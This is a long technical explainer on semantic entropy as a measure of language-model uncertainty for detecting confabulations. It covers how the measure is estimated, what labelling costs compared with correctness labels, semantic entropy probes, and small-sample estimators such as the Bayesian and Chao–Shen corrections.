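# Estimating a language model's semantic uncertainty without sampling many answers

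## What is semantic uncertainty, and why does measuring it take many answers?

Semantic uncertainty is the degree to which a language model's possible answers to one prompt differ in meaning, as opposed to wording. If a model answers the same question with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", only the wording varies. Variation in meaning is more worrying. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes a wrong one, even though the prompt is identical. They call these arbitrary wrong answers confabulations and use semantic uncertainty to find them.

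The standard measure is semantic entropy. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it a year later in *Nature*. It requires no reference answers, so researchers can compute it for any question they can put to a model. They can therefore use it both to detect errors and as a training label, for instance to teach a model when to decline to answer. However, each label requires about ten sampled answers and a second model to compare them.

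### From token probabilities to meanings

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a prompt *x* is the product of these steps:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

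If "It's" has probability 0.5 as the first token and "Paris" has probability 0.8 after it, then "It's Paris" has probability 0.4, ignoring the token that ends the answer.

That number is the probability of one string of tokens. Other strings with the same meaning have their own probabilities, and since all the probabilities must add up to one, a higher probability for one wording leaves less for the rest. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect and illustrated it with "computer" and "PC", two strings that can stand for one concept. A model may put nearly all its probability on a single meaning even though no single wording of it has a high probability. A full sentence also tends to score lower than a one-word answer with the same content, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one. Many researchers therefore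 average the log-probability over the tokens of an answer, which is called length normalisation. Farquhar and colleagues use it too, but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

Entropy is the usual measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread. It is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all outcomes, so it is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when every outcome is equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Kuhn and colleagues use a small example to show that entropy over strings counts two phrasings of the same answer as different outcomes. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the two Paris strings together have nine tenths of the probability.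 Adding their probabilities before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

### Computing semantic entropy

Semantic entropy applies this addition to everything the model could answer. Let *c* be a meaning, understood as the set of all token sequences that express it. Then

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this quantity exactly, because the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with their length and no list of all the meanings exists. The method therefore estimates it from a sample of answers, in four steps.

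1. Sample *N* answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. (Temperature is a setting that controls how often sampling departs from the most probable token.)
2. Group the answers into semantic clusters, that is, groups that share a meaning. An entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, compares the answers. Two of them belong together only if each entails the other.
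3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, and divide by the total so that the cluster probabilities sum to one.
4. Take the entropy of those cluster probabilities.

The second step needs the most care. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris." Two answers also have to entail each other to share a cluster. "BSkyB's digital service was launched on 1 October 1998" entails that the launch was in 1998, but the reverse does not hold, so the two answers go into separate clusters. Farquhar and colleagues report this case as a failure of their method, since the person asking would probably not care about the day.

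The algorithm is greedy, which reduces the number of comparisons. It puts the first answer in its own cluster, then compares each later answer with one member of each existing cluster. If the two answers entail each other, the new answer joins that cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one. Checking only one member assumes that two answers that mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other. This assumption can fail because entailment models make mistakes, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the clusters may then depend on the order of the answers.

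The two founding papers differ in the fourth step. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues averaged −log *p* over the clusters they found, weighting each equally. The 2024 estimator weights each cluster by its normalised probability, and "semantic entropy" now usually refers to this version.

A simpler version does without token probabilities. Discrete semantic entropy takes the probability of a cluster to be the share of the sampled answers that fall into it:

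$$\hat p_k = \frac{n_k}{N}, \qquad \widehat{SE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat p_k \log \hat p_k$$

where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in cluster *k* and *K* is the number of clusters. Farquhar and colleagues needed this version for GPT-4, which did not expose its token probabilities at the time, and they found that it performed about as well as the full one.

If ten answers form clusters of six, three and one, the estimated probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats. The entropy is zero when all ten answers have the same meaning and reaches its maximum, ln 10 or about 2.30 nats, when all ten differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false model outputs, divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.39 in this example.

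*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) misprints the discrete formula. The paper correctly describes the cluster probability as a fraction of the generations, but its formula divides by *K* instead of *N*. With *K* = 3, the "probabilities" in the example would be 2, 1 and 0.33.

### Why a single answer will not do

With one sampled answer, there is only one cluster, so the formula returns zero for every question. With two answers, the discrete estimate can only be zero or ln 2 (about 0.69). More samples allow a wider range of values and make rare meanings more likely to appear. A meaning with a true probability of 10% is missing from a sample of five about 59% of the time, and from a sample of ten about 35% of the time.

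Missing meanings lower the estimate. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) treated semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value and found that the discrete estimate from ten samples was lower on average. Ten has nonetheless become the customary number. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 answers per question on one dataset and found that using more than ten did not significantly improve how well the measure predicted errors. Both findings can hold because estimates that are too low for nearly every question can still rank the questions in roughly the right order.

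### Scoring the measure against errors

To test whether semantic entropy predicts errors, researchers need correctness labels, which record whether an answer is right. For example, if a question asks which European country has fado as its national music and the reference answer is "Portugal", the answer "Fado is the national music of Portugal" is labelled "correct". The label can come from a human, from comparing the answer's words with the reference, or from a judge model. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct when it overlapped enough with the reference. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the reference with a separate answer, which they drew at low temperature as the model's best attempt. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detection methods under one protocol, also uses a judge model to sort answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining,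 and excludes the abstentions from scoring.

The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Say two wrong answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.3, and two right answers have 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs, the wrong answer scores higher in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The sentence that defines AUROC in the 2023 paper has right and wrong the other way round.)

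Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage. On TriviaQA, the ten answers formed an average of 3.89 clusters when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. The gain from clustering was modest, since length-normalised entropy over strings reached 0.80 and 0.75 on the same datasets.

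The gap was wider in the 2024 experiments, which covered 30 combinations of model and dataset and used sentence-length answers. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over strings. Sentences can be paraphrased in more ways than short phrases, which may explain much of the difference. Two other baselines scored about the same as entropy over strings. One prompts the model with its own sampled answers and uses the probability it assigns to a proposed answer being true (0.698). The other is a classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations (0.687).

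These results depend on the entailment model. Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs by hand on 300 answers per dataset and found it right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, where many CoQA answers were nonsense, its accuracy was only 61%. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers after comparing its classifications with human ones.

More recent evidence shows that entailment models can fail to recognise when answers agree, which makes semantic entropy too high. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, gave entailment models 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity score was 0.29, where 1 would mean full agreement. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset,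 half of them with questions about images, standard semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of only 0.610. When Hoche and colleagues replaced the entailment model with an encoder they had trained to recognise when two answers to a question state the same fact, the mean rose to 0.726. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.577 to 0.840.

Only the comparison step changed, so it must account for the improvement. Entailment clustering does not always fail so badly, since Kuhn and colleagues had reached 0.83 on TriviaQA with the same type of entailment model and a different language model. The better encoder also has a drawback, because its training pairs came from correctness labels on another dataset. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) likewise drops the entailment model and clusters answers by the distance between their embeddings (vectors that represent a text's content). When a model is trained on semantic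 entropy, any clustering errors carry over into its training labels.

### Hidden states, probes and two separate questions

Researchers looking for measures that need less computation have largely turned to the model's own activations. For each token it processes, a language model computes a vector of numbers at every layer, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Once the model has processed the question mark in "What is the capital of France?", the hidden states for that token are available before the model has generated any of the answer. A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on hidden states without changing the language model. It might take the question mark's hidden state at one layer and return a probability of 0.1 that semantic entropy is high.

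Kossen and colleagues trained probes of this kind on semantic entropy labels and called them semantic entropy probes. A probe trained on correctness labels is a correctness probe, which papers also call an accuracy probe or P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". A semantic entropy probe is a single-generation proxy, a score that stands in for semantic uncertainty and needs at most one generated answer when used.

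Any such proxy can be tested on whether it tracks semantic entropy and on whether it predicts errors. It tracks semantic entropy if it is high where ten samples and an entailment model would have given a high value. Papers often report AUROC for both tests, but the positive cases are questions with high semantic entropy in the first and wrong answers in the second. Kossen and colleagues run the tests separately. Their probes score between about 0.7 and 0.95 on the first, depending on the model and dataset, but those scores don't directly measure how many wrong answers the probes would catch. A proxy that ranked questions exactly as semantic entropy does would predict errors exactly as well as semantic entropy does.

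Semantic entropy can be low when an answer is wrong and high when it is right. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten samples, semantic entropy is zero but the answer is wrong, so a score that flags this error has to differ from semantic entropy. Other questions have many right answers. McCabe and colleagues built a small dataset of such questions, including one with 722 acceptable answers that differ in meaning, and high semantic entropy on these questions need not signal a mistake. The later sections treat estimating semantic entropy and predicting errors separately, because a substitute for sampled training labels has to do the former, while a warning for users has to do the latter.

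## What does a semantic-uncertainty target cost, compared with a correctness label?

A semantic entropy label is a training label computed from several sampled answers to the same prompt. A correctness label needs only one answer and a way to check it, so which label takes less work depends mostly on how hard the check is. If the dataset already contains reference answers, a correctness label needs a single comparison and about a tenth as much generation as a semantic entropy label computed from ten samples. If someone first has to find the right answer, sampling ten answers may take less work.

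### Counting the entailment calls

The number of calls to the entailment model depends on how soon the greedy algorithm finds a matching cluster for each answer. Each comparison takes two calls, one in each direction. If all ten answers agree, each of the nine later answers needs one comparison, which makes 18 calls. If all ten differ, the second answer needs one comparison, the third needs two, and so on up to nine for the tenth, which makes 45 comparisons, or 90 calls.

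Cases in between depend on the order of the answers. Number the clusters in the order in which they open, and let *n*ⱼ be the size of cluster *j*. An answer that joins cluster *j* needs *j* comparisons, and the answer that opens it needs *j* − 1. With *K* clusters, the total is

$$\text{calls} = 2\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K} j\,n_j - K\right)$$

which ranges from 2(*N* − 1) to *N*(*N* − 1). Ten answers in clusters of six, three and one take 24 calls if the largest cluster opens first and the smallest last, and 44 calls in the reverse order. Questions that the model can answer tend to be near the bottom of the range. In Kuhn and colleagues' TriviaQA test they averaged about two clusters, which take between 18 and 34 calls. An implementation can save more by skipping the second direction whenever the first one fails.

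*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure. Its table comparing several ways of predicting errors lists what each method needs to obtain its training targets. A semantic entropy probe needs *S* samples and *S*² entailment comparisons per prompt. For a correctness probe, the table lists *C*_CL, the cost of acquiring a correctness label. The paper's own method, which trains a small model to predict the distribution of the answers' embeddings, needs *S* samples and *S* embedding calls.

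For ten samples, *S*² is 100, which counts every pair in both directions and each answer against itself. The greedy algorithm's worst case is 90, so *S*² is a reasonable upper bound, but it is far too high when the answers agree. Some implementations do compare every pair. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge all 45 pairs among ten answers, then put any answers connected by a chain of matches into one cluster. Clusters formed this way do not depend on the order of the answers, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size even when every answer is the same.

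The column also omits the work of choosing which layer of the language model the embedding method's small model reads. Phillips and colleagues trained probes on semantic entropy labels and chose the layer whose probe predicted those labels best, so their pipeline still needed an entailment model at that stage. Choosing the layer another way would avoid this.

### Two budgets

The table applies these formulas to two published training-set sizes. Kossen and colleagues trained their probes for short answers on 2,000 questions with ten samples each. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, used the same numbers for each of their datasets to teach a model to say that it doesn't know the answer when semantic entropy is high. Phillips and colleagues used 4,000 prompts with 32 samples each. Each cell gives the number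 of generated answers, then the number of calls to another model.

| Training target | 2,000 questions, 10 samples | 4,000 prompts, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, *S*² comparisons | 20,000 + 200,000 | 128,000 + 4,096,000 |
| Semantic entropy, greedy clustering | 20,000 + 36,000 to 180,000 | 128,000 + 248,000 to 3,968,000 |
| Answer embeddings | 20,000 + 20,000 | 128,000 + 128,000 |
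| Correctness, with a reference answer and a judge model | 2,000 + 2,000 | 4,000 + 4,000 |

The second budget has twice as many prompts as the first, but 6.4 times as many generations and about 20 times as many *S*² comparisons. The choice of comparison method therefore matters much more at 32 samples than at ten. Estimators that need fewer samples reduce both generations and comparisons.

The actual totals are slightly higher because both methods generate an eleventh answer. Kossen and colleagues generate it by always taking the most probable token, and read the hidden states from that answer. Tjandra and colleagues generate it at low temperature and use it as the answer the model should keep giving when semantic entropy is low. With 2,000 questions, this makes 22,000 generations.

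Some labels also go unused. For long answers from Llama 2 70B, Kossen and colleagues dropped the training questions whose semantic entropy lay between the 55th and 80th percentiles, because a clearer gap between high and low entropy slightly improved the probe. Discarding a quarter of the labels raises the computation per remaining label by a third.

Semantic entropy is also a number, so deciding whether to abstain requires a threshold. Tjandra and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model at each of nine thresholds and kept the threshold that did best on validation questions. The training labels needed no reference answers, but choosing the threshold did, because the validation score counts right and wrong answers. They set aside 500 questions per dataset for this. Kossen and colleagues choose a threshold without reference answers by computing it from the entropy values alone. They pick the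 split that makes the values on each side as close as possible to that side's average.

### Longer answers and larger judges

Counting generations treats a one-word answer and a page of text as equal. Phillips and colleagues write the cost of sampling as

$$S \times (T_{\text{pre}} + T_{\text{gen}}) \times C_{\text{LLM}}$$

where *T*_pre is the length of the prompt in tokens, *T*_gen is the length of the answer, and *C*_LLM is the cost of running the language model on one token. The formula charges for the prompt once per sample. Software that stores the model's intermediate results can process the prompt once and reuse it, which reduces the number of tokens to *T*_pre + *S* × *T*_gen. With a prompt of 100 tokens and answers of 10, ten samples then take 200 tokens instead of 1,100, and a single answer takes 110. The sampled target needs less than twice as many tokens as one answer, although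 generated tokens take longer than prompt tokens because the model has to produce them one after another.

This saving disappears as answers get longer. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, asking for a full sentence instead of the briefest possible answer multiplied the number of generated tokens by about six. Reasoning before the answer adds far more tokens. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question, ten samples for each of 2,000 questions take 20 million tokens, compared with 2 million for one answer each.

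The comparison step need not grow at the same rate, because the entailment model only has to compare the final answers. For each mathematics problem, Obeso and colleagues sampled ten complete solutions, used a language model to extract the final answer from each, and clustered only those answers. This adds ten extraction calls per problem but keeps the comparisons short.

Checking entailment can take more computation than sampling the answers. Tjandra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters and computed semantic entropy once with DeBERTa, a small model trained for entailment, and once with Llama 3 70B. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so we can compare the steps by multiplying tokens by billions of parameters. If the 8-billion-parameter model writes ten sentences of 25 tokens each, sampling comes to 2,000. If each entailment call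 reads 100 tokens, the 18 calls needed even when all ten answers agree come to 126,000 with Llama 3 70B, about 63 times as much as sampling, and 720 with a DeBERTa of 0.4 billion parameters.

These figures exaggerate the difference in running time, since a judge mostly processes input, which is faster per token than generating output. They still show that a target can take far more than ten times the compute of one answer when the judge is large. Tjandra and colleagues got better fine-tuned models with the larger judge in most of their comparisons, so using the smaller one to save compute can make the fine-tuned model worse.

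A long response with many facts needs more than one semantic entropy value, because a single value for a whole biography would not show which date is uncertain. Obeso and colleagues therefore compute a value for each entity, such as a name, date or citation. They cut the response off just before the entity, sample ten continuations of up to twice the entity's length, and cluster them. The median entity in one of their test sets was five tokens long. A response with 20 entities of that length would need 200 continuations of about ten tokens each, or 2,000 tokens, which is roughly the length of another long response. It would also need 900 pairwise judgements from GPT-4.1, which would probably account for most of the cost.

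### What a correctness label includes

*C*_CL varies widely depending on how the answer is checked. The simplest check compares the words of the answer with a reference, which takes almost no compute once the reference exists. Kossen and colleagues did this for short answers. Sent
ences vary too much in wording, so for those they asked GPT-4 whether the answer meant the same as the reference. They later switched to GPT-4o because it was cheaper. Smaller judges are also common. Tjandra and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, and Phillips and colleagues used Qwen3-8B. One call to any of these models replaces the 18 to 90 entailment calls that a sampled target needs.

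A correctness label can also take several generations. For their trivia questions, Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers, had a judge model grade each against the reference, and kept only the questions the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. Each label took five generations and five judge calls, and so did each discarded question. Labels made this way are less likely to depend on a lucky or unlucky sample.

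Without a reference answer, checking whether a response is correct requires research. Obeso and colleagues had no reference answers for their long responses, which ran to as many as 2,048 tokens. They had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the entities in each response, search the web for evidence on each, and mark them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify, a procedure they call expensive. Their combined training set has about 25,000 samples from five language models, of which about 22,000 are long responses labelled in this way.

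The labels still contain many errors. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a second test, Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 false details into passages based on Wikipedia. The pipeline found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. Using a stronger annotator seems to make little difference. When they relabelled 224 test responses with the larger Claude Opus 4, their detectors' measured AUROC rose by only about 0.01.

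Human experts are the other option where no reference exists. If a specialist needs three minutes per answer, 2,000 labels take 100 hours. Kossen and colleagues estimate that all the results in their paper, across five language models and four datasets, took about 300 GPU-hours and 310 CPU-hours, excluding the use of OpenAI's models through its paid interface. An hour on a rented GPU costs far less than an hour of a doctor's or lawyer's time, so sampling is very likely cheaper for specialist questions with short answers.

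The comparison is less clear for long responses. Claude labels every entity in one pass, whereas semantic entropy needs a new set of samples and comparisons for each entity. It also requires the entities' locations, which Obeso and colleagues took from Claude's annotations. Whether ten continuations and 45 judgements cost more than a few web searches depends on the prices of the models and the search service.

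Correctness labels have a further advantage when training detectors for several models, because a label for a piece of text stays valid whichever model processes it. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector for Mistral Small 24B on annotated responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a detector trained on Mistral's own responses. The same web searches can therefore supply labels for many models. Semantic entropy describes one model's answers at one temperature. A different model needs new samples because it may have low entropy on questions where the first had high entropy.

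Sampled targets need only questions. Kossen and colleagues point out that any suitable set of unlabelled prompts would do, including questions written by another language model. Making the training set ten times larger takes ten times the computing but no extra annotation. With correctness labels, the supply of questions with known answers limits the size of the training set, and adding to that supply can be the most expensive part of building it.

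### One-time cost and cost per query

All the computation described so far happens during training. Without a probe, computing semantic entropy requires generating *N* answers and clustering them for every question a user asks. With a semantic entropy probe, this is done only once for each training question. After that, the probe only multiplies a hidden state by a set of weights, which takes negligible computation compared with running the language model. Fitting the probe also takes little computation, and Kossen and colleagues needed only a CPU.

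Let *M* be the number of training prompts, *N*_train the number of samples for each, and *N*_query the number of samples that the alternative would draw for each user's question. The probe has repaid its sampling after

$$Q = \frac{M \times N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{query}}}$$

queries. If the two sample sizes are equal, they cancel and *Q* = *M*. A probe trained on 2,000 questions breaks even after about 2,000 queries, or 2,200 if the eleventh answer counts. The clustering cancels too, provided that both sides use the same entailment model and the answers vary to a similar degree. With 4,000 prompts at 32 samples, measured against ten samples per query, the figure is 12,800. A busy service would reach any of these numbers quickly, whereas a researcher who wants to score 500 answers once should sample directly.

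If reference answers already exist, a correctness probe breaks even sooner than a semantic entropy probe. It needs 2,000 generations, the same number as sampling ten answers for each of 200 queries, and its 2,000 judge calls add little. If experts have to write the references, their fees could make the correctness probe break even much later than the semantic entropy probe.

The calculation applies only while the language model stays the same. After an update, a probe may need new hidden states and new targets, in which case the count starts again. The calculation also leaves out accuracy. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes predicted errors less well than the ten-sample measure, so a user who needs the better score may have reason to keep using the ten-sample measure.

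### Reusing answers from reinforcement learning

Some training runs already generate the samples needed to compute semantic entropy. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. A group of ten answers provides what the first step of semantic entropy requires. Phillips and colleagues argue that their method therefore adds little computation in such a pipeline, even for very large models. They also name proximal policy optimisation (PPO), but PPO can work with one answer per prompt, so the saving depends on how developers set up the run.

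Comparing the answers still takes compute, and the total can be large in reinforcement learning. In a run of 1,000 updates with 256 prompts each and ten answers per prompt, computing semantic entropy for every prompt would take between 4.6 and 23 million entailment calls with greedy clustering, or 2.56 million embedding calls. If the answers are numbers, a program can compare them directly with almost no compute. Explanations in full sentences need an entailment model, and a large one could slow down the whole run.

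Training a probe takes much less, since 2,000 prompts are enough. These should come from the end of the run, because each update changes the model and early answers may no longer reflect its uncertainty. The developers also need the hidden states for those prompts. If the training software hasn't stored them, the developers can get them by running the final model once more over each prompt. The prompts may also not cover the subjects the probe is meant for. A run on mathematics and programming supplies no samples for questions about medicine or history, so the developers would have to generate those separately.

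Reuse can also reduce the work of getting correctness labels. If the reward comes from checking each answer against a reference, the run has already produced ten correctness labels per prompt, and their average shows how often the model gets that question right. Semantic entropy takes more work in this case because it also requires clustering the answers. It takes less work when the reward measures something else, such as which answer people prefer, and nobody has checked whether the answers are true.

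## How few samples can a target be built from?

Sampling ten answers per question is only a convention. If two were enough to build a target, the same number of generated answers would cover five times as many questions. But the standard estimator underestimates semantic entropy more as the sample shrinks. Better estimators remove part of this error, and one of them gives usable scores from a single answer.

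### Why small samples give low values

Discrete semantic entropy estimates each meaning's probability from its frequency in the sample, so a meaning that doesn't appear gets a probability of zero, and its true probability goes to the meanings that did appear. With *N* sampled answers, the estimate cannot exceed ln *N*. If 50 meanings are equally likely, the true entropy is 3.91 nats, but an estimate from five answers can be at most 1.61.

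The entropy estimate is too low on average even when every meaning is common. Say a model gives each of two meanings with probability 0.5, so the true entropy is 0.69 nats. Two samples have the same meaning half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and different meanings half the time, which gives 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35. For larger samples, the average shortfall is roughly (*K* − 1)/(2*N*) nats, where *K* is the true number of meanings and *N* is the number of samples.

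Samples are likely to miss some meanings even when there are few to find. McCabe and colleagues consider a model whose second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on. With five meanings and ten samples, the rarest would appear 0.88 times on average. The standard estimator that uses token probabilities doesn't help much, because it divides by the total probability of the sampled answers and so also leaves no probability for unseen meanings. McCabe and colleagues found that its estimates are too low by about as much as the frequency estimates.

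The shortfall can be large when a task allows many different answers. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models translate programming tasks into formal specifications, logical formulas that state what a program should return. They put two formulas in the same class when a solver proved them equivalent, so they needed no entailment model. Over 161 tasks, mean entropy was 1.436 bits at *N* = 5, 2.839 at *N* = 30 and 3.168 at *N* = 50 (one bit is 0.69 nats). The five-sample mean is less than half the fifty-sample mean, and the last 20 samples still raised the mean by 11.6%.

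Part of that rise may come from failed attempts, which Dai and colleagues exclude from the calculation. On one task, only 22 of 30 formulas were valid, so an entropy listed under *N* = 5 can be based on fewer than five answers. Short factual answers also vary less than formulas, so a sample of ten probably leaves out fewer meanings.

### Averaging over the possible probabilities

Many sets of meaning probabilities could have produced the same ten answers. The frequency estimate uses only the set that matches the observed shares exactly. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) instead averages the entropy over all possible sets, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.

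Suppose first that we know the number of possible meanings, *K*. The method starts from a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. The prior has a setting α, which works like a number of imaginary answers placed in every cluster before sampling. Ciosek and colleagues use 0.5 and found that 0.1 and 1.0 gave similar results in a test on one dataset. After sampling, a cluster with *n*ⱼ answers has a weight of *n*ⱼ + α, and the expected entropy is

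$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(A + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{n_j + \alpha}{A}\,\psi(n_j + \alpha + 1), \qquad A = N + K\alpha$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. For ten answers in clusters of six, three and one, the frequency estimate is 0.90 nats. This formula gives 0.87 if there are three possible meanings and 1.08 if there are five. In the second case, each of the two unseen meanings has an expected probability of 0.5/12.5, or 4%.

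The next step uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. If "Paris" has probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.4, their shared meaning has a probability of at least 0.9, since other wordings can only add to it. The method therefore discards every set of probabilities that gives this meaning less than 0.9. Each distinct string counts once, however often it appears in the sample. The bound holds only if each string's probability includes the token that ends the answer and is not normalised for length. Ciosek and colleagues found that Farquhar and colleagues' code had left out that token, so the probabilities of the sampled answers sometimes added up to more than one.

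No simple formula gives the average over the sets that remain, so the method draws many of them at random and weights each by its plausibility. Estimating the entropies this way took about 12 minutes on a CPU, while generating the answers for the experiments took more than a week on one GPU.

*K* is unknown in practice, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 training prompts per dataset to learn how often each value of *K* occurs. They then discard the values too small to account for the clusters already seen and average the estimate over the rest.

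The method also gives a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate still is. A system can keep drawing answers to a question until the variance falls below a chosen limit. (The paper prints this condition with the inequality reversed.) Sampling stops early if the first few answers agree and have high probabilities, which leaves more samples for harder questions. Ciosek and colleagues report that they matched the error detection of Farquhar and colleagues with 59% as many samples, or about six answers per question instead of ten.

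That figure excludes the samples used to learn the prior. The 200 training prompts had 100 answers each, or 20,000 in total, which is enough to label 2,000 questions with ten samples each. The method uses about four fewer answers per question, so it would take roughly 4,900 questions to offset the training samples. A smaller training set might be enough, and a prior learned on one dataset might work on another. Either would reduce the number of questions needed.

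### What one answer can and cannot provide

With one sample, the frequency estimate is zero for every question, so its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.500. The Bayesian estimate does better because it uses the probability of the sampled answer. If that probability is 0.95, only 0.05 is left for all other meanings, and with five possible meanings the entropy cannot exceed 0.27 nats. If the probability is 0.05, the entropy could be high or low, and the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

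The table gives AUROC for Llama-2-7b-chat, with the Bayesian estimate first and the frequency estimate second. NQ contains factual questions, SVAMP contains simple arithmetic word problems, and SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Dataset | *N* = 1 | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.669 / 0.500 | 0.723 / 0.652 | 0.752 / 0.730 | 0.761 / 0.749 |
| SVAMP | 0.796 / 0.500 | 0.855 / 0.748 | 0.871 / 0.849 | 0.900 / 0.888 |
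| SQuAD | 0.701 / 0.500 | 0.735 / 0.654 | 0.774 / 0.756 | 0.784 / 0.778 |
| TriviaQA | 0.688 / 0.500 | 0.737 / 0.670 | 0.763 / 0.734 | 0.778 / 0.761 |

The Bayesian estimate's average advantage falls from 0.21 with one sample to 0.08 with two, 0.02 with five and 0.01 with eight. With two samples, it does about as well as the frequency estimate does with five on every dataset except SQuAD. At *N* = 10, it still scores slightly higher than the length-normalised estimator that Farquhar and colleagues used, with 0.763 against 0.745 on NQ and 0.785 against 0.776 on SQuAD.

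The one-sample scores should be read cautiously. Every question in a dataset has the same prior and one cluster containing one answer, so only the probability of that answer can distinguish questions. A one-sample label is therefore a likelihood score on a different scale, and it involves no comparison of meanings. It also has the weakness that Holtzman and colleagues described, which is that one wording can have a low probability even when the model is certain of the meaning.

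Simpler likelihood scores can do better than the one-sample Bayesian estimate. For Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), the log-probability of one answer drawn at low temperature had a higher AUROC on three of the four datasets, including 0.695 against 0.635 on NQ. The Bayesian estimate had a much higher AUROC on SVAMP, at 0.844 against 0.645.

All these scores measure how well the estimate predicts errors, whereas a training target needs to be close to the true semantic entropy.

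### Estimating how many meanings the sample missed

McCabe and colleagues measure that closeness directly and correct the frequency estimate without token probabilities. They borrow their method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in an area from a limited number of sightings. If many species appear only once in the records, there are probably others nobody has seen. Here the species are meanings, and their total number is the semantic alphabet size.

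The Good–Turing estimate of the probability covered by the sample is 1 − *f*₁/*N*, where *f*₁ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once and *N* is the number of sampled answers. For ten answers in clusters of six, three and one, *f*₁ is 1 and the coverage is 0.9. Dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an alphabet size of 3.33. This division treats unseen meanings as about as likely as the observed ones, so it tends to underestimate the alphabet size when the unseen meanings are rare.

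The Chao–Shen estimator corrects the entropy by first multiplying each meaning's share by the coverage, 0.9, to leave room for unseen meanings. It then takes −*p* log *p* for each adjusted share *p* and divides it by 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the chance that a meaning with that probability appears in the sample. If that chance is 61%, dividing by 0.61 increases the meaning's term to account for similarly probable meanings that didn't appear.

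| Answers in cluster | Adjusted probability *p* | −*p* log *p* | Chance of appearing | Corrected term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.354 | 0.957 | 0.369 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.217 | 0.611 | 0.355 |

The corrected terms add up to 1.06 nats, compared with 0.90 before. Most of the increase comes from the cluster with a single answer.

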